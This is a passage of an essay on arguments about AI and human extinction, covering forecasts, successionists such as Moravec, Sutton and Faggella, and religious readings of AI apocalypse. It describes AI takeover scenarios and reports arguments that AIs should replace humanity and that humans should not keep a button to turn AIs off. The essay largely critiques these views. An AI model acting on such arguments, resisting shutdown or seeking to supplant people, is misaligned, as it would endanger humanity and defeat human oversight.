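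The usual reply is that human researchers are slow to train and cannot be copied. If AI systems did the research, each improvement would add to the number and quality of the researchers, which might outweigh the growing difficulty of the problems. Both sides accept that these two effects exist but disagree about which is stronger. AI systems already do part of this research, so people can begin to measure them, but the results may not hold once humans stop directing the work.

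If Thorstad is right, superhuman machines might still arrive, only more gradually, and Bostrom's points about goals and resources would still apply to them. But a slow arrival would make it much less likely that one machine could overpower everyone before anyone noticed its mistakes. The claim that we get only one attempt would then lose most of its support, and the more extreme probabilities should fall too.

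Torres objects to the stories themselves. In a footnote, Torres calls the scenario by Kokotajlo and his colleagues "mostly sci-fi speculation" with little basis in reality and points to the conjunction fallacy. People tend to find a detailed story more believable than a bare one, although every added detail makes the whole story less likely to be true. If a scenario has ten steps and each has an 80 per cent chance of following from the last, the whole sequence has only about an 11 per cent chance of happening.

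This is a good warning to readers of *AI 2027*, and the survey answers suggest that AI researchers need it too, but it doesn't show that human extinction by AI is improbable. *AI 2027* describes one way it could happen, and there could be many others. The chance that at least one of them happens is higher than the chance of any particular one.

Defenders can make the opposite mistake of treating thousands of disaster scenarios as independent, when nearly all of them depend on the same three steps: somebody must build a machine that can defeat humanity, its goals must conflict with our survival, and nobody must correct it in time. If one of these steps is unlikely, so is every scenario that depends on it. An argument about AI extinction is therefore better directed at these steps than at details such as biological weapons or the predicted year.

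### Does an old story make a forecast false?

These forecasts clearly resemble earlier fiction, which tempts some people to dismiss them as science fiction and others to infer that so many warnings over so long a time must contain some truth.

The first inference fails as it stands, because where an idea came from does not settle whether it is true. H. G. Wells wrote about "atomic bombs" in a 1914 novel, which the physicist Leo Szilard read before he worked out how a nuclear chain reaction might release atomic energy. Someone who dismissed the bomb in 1940 because it had appeared in a novel would have been wrong about the physics. Good acknowledged his own debt when he wrote, "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously."

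Still, the resemblance is a reason for care. If people would have told the same story whatever the evidence, their sincere belief in it is poor evidence, and the forecast has to rely on its arguments alone. Readers can also look for events that suit the plot but that the argument doesn't support. One is the sudden waking of Vinge's network, which a trend of faster hardware doesn't explain. Another is the meeting in *AI 2027* at which a few people choose between survival and death. A single turning point makes for good drama, but the real decisions may be spread over many years and many companies. Bostrom's premises about goals and resources don't depend on such scenes.

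The failed dates are a better reason to doubt these forecasts than their resemblance to fiction. Good was wrong about the twentieth century, and Platt's joke about the thirty-year promise had a point, so anyone should be cautious about the next date. The failures are weaker evidence about extinction itself, because nobody would be left to record a correct forecast of it. Any list we can read will contain only failed forecasts and those whose dates haven't arrived.

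The many warnings that machines will replace humanity are closely related, so their number is not good evidence that the danger is real. Turing had read Butler, Good had worked with Turing, and Vinge quoted Good at length. Muehlhauser's timeline places Butler, Čapek, Williamson and Good in one sequence, and he describes their ideas as passing from mind to mind and changing on the way. The writers also gave quite different reasons for the same ending. Butler, who called his own theory absurd, pointed to people buying useful machines, while Bostrom pointed to a superintelligence indifferent to humans.

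An old prediction gains support when its specific claims turn out to be true. Good wrote in 1965 that the first ultraintelligent machine would probably use a very large artificial neural network, learn partly through positive and negative reinforcement, and be highly skilled with language. Many AI researchers thought for decades that this was the wrong approach, but it describes today's leading systems rather well. He also expected tiny radio transmitters to connect the artificial neurons, which nobody uses. His success is a reason to respect his judgement of how such machines would work. It is much weaker evidence that they would explode in ability or do away with us, because he could have been right about the neural network and wrong about everything he thought would follow.

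People who knew the subject well gave Joy a third response: his worries were "old hat", and experts had already written about them. Joy did not think a warning was true because it was old, but he had no patience with people who treated its familiarity as an answer. He wrote that "knowing is not a rationale for not acting."

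## Why do some people welcome replacement by AI?

Bill Joy was alarmed in 2000 partly by the work of Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. Moravec expected robots to displace humanity during the twenty-first century and looked forward to it. Critics now use the word *successionists* for people who want AI to replace humanity, or who think nobody should resist it. The word is recent, but most of the successionists' case is already in Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988).

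### Mind children

In Moravec's account, early organisms passed on almost everything through their genes, but people also pass on culture. They store it in their nervous systems, in libraries and increasingly in computers, and it has moved much faster since the invention of printing. Culture still depends on living people, but machines do more each year to keep it going. Moravec predicts that once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, culture will pass from one generation of machines to the next, and our DNA "will find itself out of a job".

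Moravec called this a "genetic takeover", a phrase from the Scottish chemist Graham Cairns-Smith, who had suggested that the first living things stored their hereditary information in clay crystals. On that theory, DNA began as an aid to the crystals and later replaced them. Moravec thought that machines would replace DNA in a similar way, and he didn't regard this as a great loss. He pointed out that our genes usually survive in our relatives, while much of what a person has learned dies with that person. Anyone who identifies more with that learning than with their genes may well prefer machines as its carrier.

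In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) expected the takeover to start gently. Robots would match human reasoning between 2030 and 2040 and do all the work soon afterwards. Governments would tax the robot companies and pay everyone a pension from birth, which he described as the comfortable retirement of "the original-model human race". Robots would not vote, and their builders would make them enjoy serving. Anyone who wanted to become more than human would have to give up their legal rights, take a severance payment and leave Earth.

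In *Superhumanism*, a 1995 interview for *Wired* magazine, Moravec told the writer Charles Platt that the danger would come from space, where robot companies would do their research away from taxes and regulation. Sooner or later a company would go bankrupt and leave its research division there unsupervised, as "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". These machines would use up the nearby matter and sunlight, spread towards Earth and take it over. Moravec did not think humanity would last long after that, but he expected the end to be quick and painless. The machines would be curious about their origins and could reconstruct all of us in simulation. "I don't consider it a demise," he said. He thought a generation of robots would no more mean our extinction than a generation of children means the extinction of their parents.

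Moravec was confident partly because he expected robots to learn everything from us and so keep many of our values, but his own account makes this doubtful. In the 1994 talk he says that the machines in space will redesign themselves at will, that the laws built into them will matter less and less, and that slower beings will probably be eaten. He adds that this may be a routine fate for humans who stay too long on Earth. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum told Platt that *Mind Children* was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*, and the mathematician Roger Penrose called some of its ideas "horrific".

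### Joining the machines

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who has worked on AI since the 1960s, welcomes a future in which people merge with machines instead of giving way to them. He wrote in 2005, in the chapter published as the Kurzweil Library's *Singularity is Near*, that biological thinking would merge with technology to create a world "that is still human but that transcends our biological roots". In Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he kept his earlier dates of 2029 for machines that can do anything a person can do and 2045 for the merger. He said our brains would connect wirelessly to computers in the cloud, and thinking would feel much as it does now, except that our thoughts would go deeper. When people tell him they would never agree to it, he answers that twenty years ago they did not expect to carry phones everywhere.

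Kurzweil's evidence is a chart showing that the number of calculations a dollar buys has grown at a steady exponential rate since 1939. The chart is good evidence about the price of computing, but it does not show that someone who merges with AI remains the same person. If the cloud half of somebody's thinking starts out equal to the brain half and doubles every year, which is about the rate Kurzweil gives for computing, then after ten years it is roughly a thousand times larger, and the brain contributes about a tenth of one per cent of the thinking. At that point it is hard to say how merging differs from being replaced, even if the person enjoyed the process.

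Moravec recognized this and accepted it, writing in 1994 that humanity would either have produced "a worthy successor" or have transformed itself into something new, depending on one's point of view. The poet and novelist Brad Leithauser was troubled by it. His *No Loyalty to DNA* (1989) argues that mortality shapes our lives so thoroughly that a human being who cannot die may not be a human being at all. "Hamlet" and "Gilgamesh" reach us across centuries because we are as helpless before death as the people in them. Leithauser suggested that man may make himself extinct by making himself immortal.

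### The idea reaches the AI companies

Moravec was a professor who worked with a small robot truck. Some of the people who now express similar views build or finance the leading AI systems, though in several cases there is little evidence of what they believe.

Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, is the most famous example. At a birthday party for Elon Musk in 2015, he is supposed to have argued that digital life is the next, desirable step in cosmic evolution. He also accused Musk of being a "speciesist", someone who favours his own species out of prejudice, as a racist favours his own race. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* takes its account of the argument about evolution from the physicist Max Tegmark, who recalled it in his book *Life 3.0*. Tegmark and Musk both disagreed with Page, so the story rests on his opponents' memory of a conversation at a party. It may be quite accurate,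 but it is weaker evidence than something Page had written.

Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta won the Turing Award, the highest award in computer science, for helping to develop reinforcement learning, which trains machines by reward. A journalist asked him whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, which excerpts a *Wall Street Journal* essay of October 2025, reports that his answer began, "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA." Moravec had once said that he had "no loyalty to DNA".

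Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began online in 2022, and its followers want to develop AI as fast as possible. Its founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, posted as "Based Beff Jezos" and wrote that the movement has no particular allegiance to "the biological substrate". The British philosopher Nick Land had developed a darker version of accelerationism in the 1990s. He treated capitalism as a machine intelligence that was assembling itself out of human resources and would eventually discard humans. "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future," he wrote in 1994. Unlike the roboticist Hans Moravec, Land doesn't promise people a comfortable retirement or resurrection, and his work appeals to those who find Moravec's cheerfulness embarrassing.

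The writer and businessman Daniel Faggella has done the most to turn the idea into a cause. He says the proper aim of advanced AI is a "Worthy Successor", an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that "you would gladly prefer that it (not humanity)" decide the future of life. In June 2025 he held a symposium on this in a San Francisco mansion. According to a press report reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, the invitation said the event was about a "posthuman transition", not AI as a permanent tool for humanity.

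A second symposium followed in September 2025 at the New York Academy of Sciences. The journalist Sigal Samuel attended on condition that she name only the keynote speakers, and described it the following May in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Attendees included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that advise the American government. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience that AI should be a tool for human flourishing. Faggella replied that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with Carson. Afterwards, a biologist said that only a select group of humans would make it through the merger with AI. A researcher from a major AI company said he was fine with nobody surviving, because the systems had learned from human writing and so the human spirit would live on.

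Samuel concludes that successionism is becoming highly influential, though some of her examples support this better than others. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen listed e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints", but he also declares in his manifesto that humans will always be the masters of technology, which is the opposite of succession. Sam Altman's message to Verdon, "you cannot outaccelerate me", reads like a joke between rivals. Some people, such as Carson, attended in order to disagree.

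Estimates of the movement's size conflict as well. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025), published in *Tech Policy Press*, says that the wish to replace our species with AI has become "wildly popular" in Silicon Valley. It cites the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who says he often meets AI workers who think a future without people would be better, some of whom think it unethical to have a "bio baby". But Lanier also told the *Wall Street Journal* that few people believe this, and that they matter because of the positions they hold. His remark to the *Journal* is probably the better guide, since neither he nor Torres offers a count.

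### Children who replace our children

The oldest successionist argument is that AIs are our children, because we made them and they learned what they know from us. Parents do not own their children or control them forever, and good parents hope their children will surpass them. Successionists conclude that we should bring AIs up well and then let them take over. Sutton asks whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who did something wrong, and says that much of the discussion about AI assumes we should have such a button for AIs.

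Systems trained on billions of pages of human writing fit Moravec's comparison of AIs to children better than anything he had in his laboratory. But when ordinary children take over from their parents, the species carries on, whereas AIs that replaced humanity would replace the next generation as well as the present one. The comparison therefore leaves out human children, who have the most to lose. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, makes the related point in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* that most people want their own children to inherit the future, and a successionist has to overrule them by force or trickery.

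Sutton's button is a fair challenge to anyone who accepts that AIs are persons. But parents do restrain a child who is about to kill someone, and they don't usually have to consider whether the child could kill all of humanity. Parents also know roughly what kind of creature a child will grow into, because they were once children themselves.

### Greater minds

Successionists also argue that greater minds have greater value. The philosopher Derek Shiller has given this argument a form precise enough to test, which runs roughly as follows:

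1. A life matters because of what is good in it, and what the creature is made of makes no difference.
2. Artificial creatures could have better lives than humans.
3. Resources are finite, and the resources that keep humans alive could support artificial creatures more effectively.
4. Once that is true, we should choose artificial children over natural ones.

Shiller concludes that we should then "engineer our extinction". Faggella expresses the same idea by comparing consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that currently carries it, and says something else may be able to carry it much further.

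The second premise assumes that the machines will have lives at all. George Eliot's Theophrastus imagined successors that do everything people do but feel nothing, and nobody yet has a test that would show whether the machines we create feel anything. Scott Alexander, a co-writer of *AI 2027*, takes a middle position in *Should The Future Be Human?*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He would be more willing to accept AIs as heirs if they were conscious, if there were many distinct individuals among them, and if they cared about art and philosophy. He notes that even a machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would study physics, because that would help, but that it might have no use for music. An AI could be vastly more capable than a person without meeting any of these conditions.

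Samuel rejects the first premise. She argues that value is always value *to* someone, that there is no cosmic position from which to rank species, and that "we're valuable to us." Successionists can reply that slave owners were also valuable to themselves, and Page's charge of speciesism was meant for this kind of argument. But that reply works only against someone who thinks that AIs count for nothing. On Samuel's principle, a conscious AI's life has value to the AI, which gives us a reason not to mistreat it, but we are still free to refuse to trade our lives for better ones.

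Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would still need a rule that most people reject, one that would allow killing one person so that two happier people could have the house. Shiller's proposal is milder, because it is about choosing which children to create. But the decision would bind people who had not agreed to it, and Kulveit argues that the living have no right to decide this for every possible future generation. Yoshua Bengio has warned for some years about the few people who would like AI to replace humanity, because a small group with a powerful enough system could act on that wish without asking anyone else.

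### Whatever happens anyway

Many successionists say that the question of approval hardly arises, because succession is coming whatever we think of it. Sutton gave the argument in four steps in a podcast interview in September 2025:

1. No government or other body speaks for humanity as a whole and can decide for it.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level.
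4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concluded that succession to AIs, or to humans enhanced by AI, was more or less inevitable. The first step of his argument faces the same objection as Vinge's claim that nobody can stop the Singularity, which is that rivals could agree to a ban. The fourth is a generalisation with exceptions, since physicists don't run the countries they live in and the cleverest people in most organisations work for somebody else. Sutton could correctly reply that the gap between a superintelligence and a person would be much wider than the gap between a physicist and a president, but then human history would give his argument little support.

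Verdon appeals instead to physics, drawing on the work of Jeremy England, who studies how matter exposed to a flow of energy can rearrange itself to absorb and disperse more of it. Verdon infers that the universe tends towards futures in which matter captures more and more energy, and that people should help this along. If that outcome were guaranteed, our help would be unnecessary. A tendency in nature also isn't a reason to promote it, since roofs tend to decay and people still have good reason to repair them.

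The fact that something will happen does not mean it would be good, or even that we should not resist it. Every patient will eventually die, but doctors still treat them because when and how people die matters a great deal. Kulveit adds that ideologies that ended in genocide have regularly claimed to know where history was going.

In one conversation with Platt, Moravec argued both that replacement was inevitable and that it would be voluntary. He told Platt that people like him were "mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder" and that progress is inflicted on people just as evolution is. When Platt asked about the rights of people who objected, Moravec answered that they would get used to it, and then that nobody would be forced. People would buy a cleaning robot, he said, then one that learns, then one that seems conscious and loves them. This account is plausible, but people would choose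 each purchase without ever being offered a choice about the final result.

### Broad and narrow humanity

The last argument is that replacement would not end humanity. If "humanity" includes whatever descends from us, and AIs descend from us, then humanity survives for as long as they do.

Under two influential definitions, humanity could outlive *Homo sapiens*. Nick Bostrom has defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life". The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" for *Homo sapiens* and also for any descendants with at least comparable moral status, "even if they are non-biological". Torres argues that a superintelligence would meet Bostrom's definition, since it would be intelligent and would have originated on Earth, so humanity in that sense would not go extinct even if the machine killed every one of us. If the machine also had at least comparable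 moral status and counted as our descendant, humanity would continue on Greaves and MacAskill's definition too, and the killing would be something like a genocide within humanity.

Torres objects that such definitions hide a disagreement. Two people may both say that we must prevent human extinction, even though one wants to preserve *Homo sapiens* and the other is working to supersede it. In the academic paper, Torres asks only for clarity. In *Tech Policy Press*, Torres calls the broad definition a "trick" and distinguishes two events that it conflates. *Terminal extinction* happens when our species dies out, and *final extinction* happens when it dies out and leaves no successors. According to Torres, successionists care only about preventing final extinction.

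The word "trick" seems too strong for philosophers who publish their definitions. Greaves and MacAskill needed a word for everyone whose interests might count in the far future, and they defined the one they used. Bostrom's wider theory also counts permanently ruining intelligent life's chances of a desirable future as an existential catastrophe, so he can condemn the paperclip machine even though it would be "humanity" under his definition. But people tend to repeat a paper's slogan without its definitions. The 2023 statement on "the risk of extinction from AI" did not define its terms, so somebody who would welcome the right successor could have signed it in good faith.

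This ambiguity may explain why the investor Peter Thiel hesitated in the summer of 2025 when the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether he would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel said there were "so many questions implicit in this" and, when Douthat pressed him, said yes. Many people took the hesitation as a confession that he did not want humanity to survive. The rest of his answer suggests that he was thinking about the word "human", since he wanted people to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies and become immortal. He also said that he would rather keep his body than become a computer program. Torres accepts that Thiel does not seem to want separate AIs to replace us, but still describes his goal as a new species. Such a change would end humanity by the narrow definition but not by the broad one.

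Descent alone doesn't show that humanity would survive in its AI heirs. A machine devoted to making paperclips would descend from us as surely as a wise and happy one, but hardly anybody would feel that humanity had survived in it. If the heirs must carry on something we value, the argument's supporters have to say what that is and show that the heirs have it. The argument from survival therefore depends on the one about greater minds and shares its difficulties. It also assumes that a mind is a pattern that can move from one body to another, which many philosophers dispute.

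### Is it the dying or the absence that is bad?

Torres sorts views about human extinction by separating the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct, much as people separate dying from being dead. Nearly everyone agrees that going extinct would be bad if it caused suffering or cut lives short. People disagree about the state that follows:

- **Equivalence views.** Only the dying is bad. If everyone freely decided not to have children, the end of the species would harm nobody and would not be bad at all.
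- **Further-loss views.** The absence of humanity is a loss in addition to any deaths. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought that a universal refusal to have children would be the greatest of conceivable crimes.
- **Pro-extinctionist views.** The absence is better than our continued existence, because it ends human suffering or the damage we do to other species. Most people who think this, including the philosopher David Benatar, accept only voluntary means.

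If a catastrophe killed more and more people over a week, all three groups would agree that it got worse as the deaths mounted. When the last person died, equivalence theorists would think the badness had stopped growing, pro-extinctionists would think things had improved, and further-loss theorists would think things had suddenly become much worse. The philosopher Derek Parfit, who held a further-loss view, thought the difference between losing 99 per cent of humanity and losing all of it was far greater than the difference between peace and losing 99 per cent.

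The size of the further loss depends on what one expects to be missing. Mary Shelley's Verney listed philosophy, music and the stage. The philosopher Günther Anders thought that the dead would die a second time, since nobody would remember them. Some longtermists, who give great moral weight to the far future, count the people who might have lived. One estimate, which includes digital people in computers around other stars, is at least 10^58. The deaths of eight billion people barely change a total that large. A reader may take this as a reason to prevent extinction by any means or to distrust the method.

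Torres places successionists among the pro-extinctionists, because they favour the end of *Homo sapiens*. Their answers to particular cases suggest a different home.

| What happens | Equivalence view | Further-loss view | Pro-extinctionist view | Successionists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines kill everyone and leave nothing of value | Very bad | Much worse than the deaths alone | Killing very bad, absence an improvement | Much worse than the deaths alone |
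| People freely stop having children and nothing follows | Not bad | Very bad | Good | Very bad |
| People freely stop having children and happy, conscious AIs follow | Not bad | Depends on whether the AIs carry on what mattered | Good, unless the AIs suffer in turn | Good |

Successionists agree with the further-loss column wherever it has a definite answer. They want a universe full of minds, and Benatar would prefer one without them, so giving both the same name is confusing. Torres partly concedes this in a note, writing that some further-loss views become pro-extinctionist if one adopts the narrow definition of humanity. Successionists think that good enough heirs would make up for our absence, while people who love human beings in particular think that nothing would, just as a better child does not make up for the loss of one's own.

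Torres's list of pro-extinctionists also includes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has said that he would ultimately sacrifice humanity if that were the only reliable way to create godlike beings that cared about each other and had fun. But he is a poor example of someone trying to bring about human extinction. He is campaigning for a halt to AI development because he expects that present methods would not produce such beings. Faggella is a better example because he is actively recruiting supporters.

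Torres holds an equivalence view, with some sympathy for the other two, and thinks that mass killing by a superintelligence would be unimaginably terrible for the ordinary reason that people would suffer and die. On that view, a successionist who promises that humanity's successors will be wonderful has not answered the main objection, which concerns the eight billion people already alive.

### Why the idea spreads

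Kulveit asks why successionism might catch on, leaving aside whether it is true. People who build advanced AI usually know the argument that it could be catastrophic, but they also want to think of themselves as good, and the two are uncomfortable to hold together. Grief at becoming obsolete, fear of ending up on the wrong side of history, and a long habit of assuming that technology makes life better add to the discomfort. Ideas that relieve this tension will spread whether or not they are true, and successionism relieves nearly all of it, because in its account the builder is a hero and the future turns out well.

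Kulveit argues that an ideology welcoming replacement can emerge without anyone designing it. People combine existing ideas, including disgust at human cruelty, the campaign against speciesism and the belief in progress, and repeat the combinations that comfort them. Chatbots may now contribute, because some persuade users that the chatbot is conscious and deserves moral consideration.

In Vox's *How to fall in love with humanity again* (2026), the philosopher Shannon Vallor says people are lonelier, more tired and less able to trust one another because institutions and local networks of care have broken down. In her view, many then mistake contempt for humanity, a symptom of that breakdown, for a more enlightened outlook. She grants that older humanists were wrong to deny feelings and intelligence to animals, but thinks some people have gone from correcting that mistake to giving up on human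 beings altogether. Samuel also wants a better humanism, since people have always changed themselves and "stay as you are" is not much of an answer to someone who asks what we should become.

Both explanations are plausible, but neither comes with a test. Kulveit says that successionism is one of the less common ways to ease the builder's discomfort, and that "it's better if the good guys develop AGI" is more popular. His theory may explain why people in AI companies want some comforting story, but not why a few of them choose this one. It implies that successionism should be most common among the people closest to the work, which a survey could check. The theory fits Moravec poorly. He had loved machines since he was four, and he was cheerful about human extinction when hardly anyone was asking roboticists to feel guilty about it.

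Explaining why people believe something does not show that they are wrong, since people may accept a true conclusion because it is comforting. Kulveit knows this and puts his counter-arguments in an appendix, but a reader who replied to his post thought it was bad form to psychologise opponents before answering them. The same reader said one could write a very similar essay about people who fear AI, whose belief also gives them a heroic part in the most important events in history. Kulveit replied that he had somewhat overlapping concerns about that side and had notes for such an essay.

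## Is the AI apocalypse a religious story?

Kulveit explained successionism by the comfort it gives to people who build AI. Robert Geraci, an American scholar of religion, had already argued that engineers who look forward to life among intelligent machines have taken over the expectations of ancient Jews and Christians and left out God. His *Apocalyptic AI* (2008) describes early Jewish and Christian believers in an apocalypse as people who felt alienated from the world, wanted a heavenly new one, and expected to live there in purified bodies. Geraci found the same three elements, presented as science, in popular books about robots. Those books promised eternal life, but other scholars have since extended his comparison to warnings of human extinction.

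### What Geraci compared

The ancient texts in Geraci's comparison include 1 Enoch, 4 Ezra, 2 Baruch, the letters of Paul and Revelation. In them, the world is divided between good and evil, and evil has the upper hand. *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity. Then came new religious movement—Apocalyptic AI*, an excerpt from a later book by Geraci, treats the triumph of evil as crucial, because people who think good is winning don't need rescue. In these texts, death is the plainest sign that evil rules, but God has a fixed plan and will soon replace this world with a better one. Human beings, tainted by sin, need new bodies to live in it.

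*The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) describes the modern version of the apocalyptic story, drawing mainly on two books by Moravec and two by Kurzweil. Moravec and Kurzweil divide the world into a valuable mind and a body that holds it back by learning slowly, forgetting quickly and dying. Moravec wrote that the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" is the worst aspect of death. In their story, technological evolution replaces God as the rescuer, and its arrival is just as certain. The new kingdom is a virtual world where uploaded minds live for ever, at first in robot bodies and later without any. Both writers think the dead can return too, because a person is a pattern and a good enough copy is as good as the original.

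Some of these parallels are closer than others. Kurzweil called the work a "spiritual quest" and wrote of the need for a new religion, so Geraci hardly has to interpret him. The parallel in attitudes to the body is looser. Geraci notes that most ancient believers objected only to sinful bodies and hoped for better ones, whereas Moravec and Kurzweil expect people to do without physical bodies in the end. Despair at death is also not unique to Judaism and Christianity. The Babylonian hero Gilgamesh looked for a way to escape death more than a thousand years before anyone wrote an apocalypse.

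To find out who held these ideas, Geraci interviewed roboticists, AI researchers and users of Second Life, an online world where people meet and talk through virtual bodies, for his 2010 book *Apocalyptic AI*. In Second Life he found apocalyptic ideas among committed transhumanists and, more loosely, among many other users. At Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked, many people told him they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims, though many of the older staff had read *Mind Children*. In a survey advertised on a robotics website, 30 per cent of the enthusiasts who replied had read at least one book of this kind. People who answer such a survey are probably keener than most, and reading a book isn't the same as believing it. The fieldwork shows how far the ideas had spread, but the claim about where they came from depends on the comparison of texts.

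He also cites Japan, where engineers and the public had different expectations, as evidence for a religious origin. In Shinto, sacred power can be present in trees, rocks and manufactured objects. When Japanese factories installed their early industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals and workers brought flowers. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature, the potential for buddhahood, though he doubted that we could ever be sure a robot was conscious. On this view robots already have a place in the world, and people can live with them without leaving the body or waiting for a new age.

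The contrast fits Geraci's theory, but a single country can't confirm it, because Japan differs from the United States in many ways besides religion. Geraci says even the Japanese case needs considerably more data. In 2010 he also thought scholars had no idea how India's religions might affect robots there.

### Monks, engineers and chief executives

The historian David Noble had told a much longer version of this history in *The Religion of Technology* (1997). He began with medieval monks and scholars who came to see the useful arts as a way to recover the perfection that Adam lost in the Fall. He followed this hope through early modern scientists, many of whom expected Christ's thousand-year reign on Earth, to the engineers of spaceflight, AI and genetics. His case is strongest for the earlier figures, who were open about their religion. He relies more on interpretation for the twentieth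 century, when, as Geraci puts it, writers camouflaged the sacred elements.

Beth Singler, an anthropologist at the University of Zurich, studies people who talk about AI in these terms today. Singler (2025) describes religion and AI as "entangled", a looser relation than one descending from the other, which allows ideas to pass in both directions. In *The Eschatological Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), she and the Cambridge scholar Fraser Watts compare AI research to a movement awaiting the millennium. They observe that people call new programs AI, while the ultimate goal, a machine equal to human intelligence, always seems to lie in the future.

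Scholars now extend the comparison to the heads of AI companies and their critics. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, sees Moravec, Kurzweil and their present successors as sharing a dream in which technology repairs a broken world, extends the body's life and frees the mind from matter. Lagerkvist, Scheuer and Coeckelbergh (2026), in *Prophetic memory*, call Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Geoffrey Hinton, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the historian Yuval Noah Harari "pastoral bros" and argue that they unintentionally repeat the habits of the Hebrew prophets. Like Isaiah or Jeremiah, they speak in times of crisis, claim to see what is coming, and mix doom with hope.

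Lagerkvist and her colleagues give a few striking examples. They compare Harari's warning that AI might extinguish consciousness and turn the universe into "a realm of utter darkness" with Jeremiah's vision of an emptied land under heavens without light. Other examples are weak, such as the connection they draw between a Hebrew word for prophet that means "seer" and Altman telling an interviewer that "we'll see in the coming years" a serious challenge to Google. They admit that the remark may sound commonplace and reply that it matters who makes it, but any chief executive talks about what the coming years will bring.

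Lagerkvist and colleagues also make their theory very hard to refute. When Harari says he is not a prophet, they point out that the prophet Amos said the same. If both claiming and refusing the title make someone resemble a prophet, it is unclear what would count against the resemblance. They do acknowledge one large difference, that the Hebrew prophets spoke for a god, while the AI experts rely on study and practice.

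### A new world or none

Moynihan takes the opposing view that concern about extinction is a modern, scientific idea and not a secular copy of Judgement Day, since extinction has no moral and leads to nothing. Geraci makes a similar distinction. He thinks Hollywood films about the end of the world are "eschatological" and wrongly called apocalyptic, because they show the old world ending without the new one that believers were waiting for.

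Comparing Revelation with Geraci's two main authors and one of the bleakest recent warnings, Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, shows where each side is right.

| | Revelation | Moravec and Kurzweil | Yudkowsky and Soares |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is wrong now? | Evil powers rule and the faithful suffer | Bodies are slow, forgetful and mortal | Companies are building something they can't control |
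| What brings the end? | God, by a fixed plan | Technological evolution, which nobody can stop | A superintelligence, if anyone builds one |
| When? | "Soon" | By about the middle of this century | No date |
| Who judges? | God, out of written books | Nobody | Nobody |
| Who is saved? | The righteous, including the dead | Anyone who uploads, and perhaps the dead | Nobody |
| What follows? | A new heaven and earth without death | A universe full of thought | Nothing that people would value |
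| What should the audience do? | Stay faithful | Look forward to it | Prevent it |

Moravec's and Kurzweil's prophecies share most of Revelation's features, including salvation, a new world and the return of the dead, but they leave out the judge, who mattered greatly to ancient believers. In Revelation, the souls of the martyrs cry out to ask how long God will wait before avenging them. The hopeful AI prophecies promise to overcome death without offering any remedy for injustice. If Moravec's machines reconstructed everybody in simulation, they would bring back murderers along with their victims.

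The warning by Yudkowsky and Soares has no salvation and no judge. It also lacks the dualism Geraci describes, because they want to keep the present world rather than escape it. In their forecast everyone dies, including the engineers who built the machine and children who had never heard of it, and nobody deserves it more than anyone else. That is much closer to Byron's *Darkness* than to Revelation, and Moynihan's description fits it well. Thelot compares fears of superintelligence with the war of Gog and Magog, which in Jewish tradition comes before the messiah's redemption, but the parallel fails for people who expect no redemption.

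The warnings resemble older prophetic oracles, such as Isaiah's, which Geraci distinguishes from apocalypses. In the Book of Jonah, the prophet tells the people of Nineveh that their city has forty days left. They fast and repent, and God spares the city. Like Jonah's message, Yudkowsky and Soares's warning is meant to get people to prevent the disaster it predicts, whereas people in Revelation can't stop the end. Lagerkvist and her colleagues similarly write that a prophet's presence was a reason for hope, since people might still avert the catastrophe.

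Many people who fear AI also believe it could bring a paradise. Yudkowsky imagines godlike beings, and Altman promised in 2022 that AI would help to cure all diseases and colonise space, a year before he signed the statement on extinction. In these forecasts, a good superintelligence brings something like heaven and a bad one brings death. This closely resembles the Last Judgement, in which people meet different fates according to what they have done. In the AI version, however, everyone shares one fate, which depends on whether some engineers got their work right.

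### Arithmetic and the last day

Forecasters of AI and readers of the Bible have both worked out dates. Revelation says that the end is near and counts out periods such as 1,260 days, but gives no year, so later readers calculated one. The best-known American case is William Miller, a farmer and Baptist preacher in New York State. He started from a verse in Daniel which says that 2,300 days must pass before the cleansing of the sanctuary, and he took each day to mean a year. He counted from 457 BC, when a Persian king issued a decree that he connected with the rebuilding of Jerusalem:

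2,300 − 457 = 1843

Because the calendar has no year 0, the calculation gives 1844, and many of William Miller's followers settled on 22 October. Tens of thousands of people expected Christ to return that day. When he didn't, most of them gave up the date, but one group concluded that the event had taken place unseen in heaven. The Seventh-day Adventist Church grew out of that group.

Kurzweil, like Miller, arrives at a year by extending a series of numbers, but anybody can check the price of computing, whereas Miller could only defend one reading of scripture with another. In a 2018 post for CenSAMM, a British centre that studies apocalyptic movements, Geraci grants that measured progress is more promising than somebody's vision in the night. But he objects that extending a chart can't account for surprises or economic limits, and that growth can't stay exponential for ever. He adds that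 the leap from better robots and email software to godlike machines is larger than its proponents admit.

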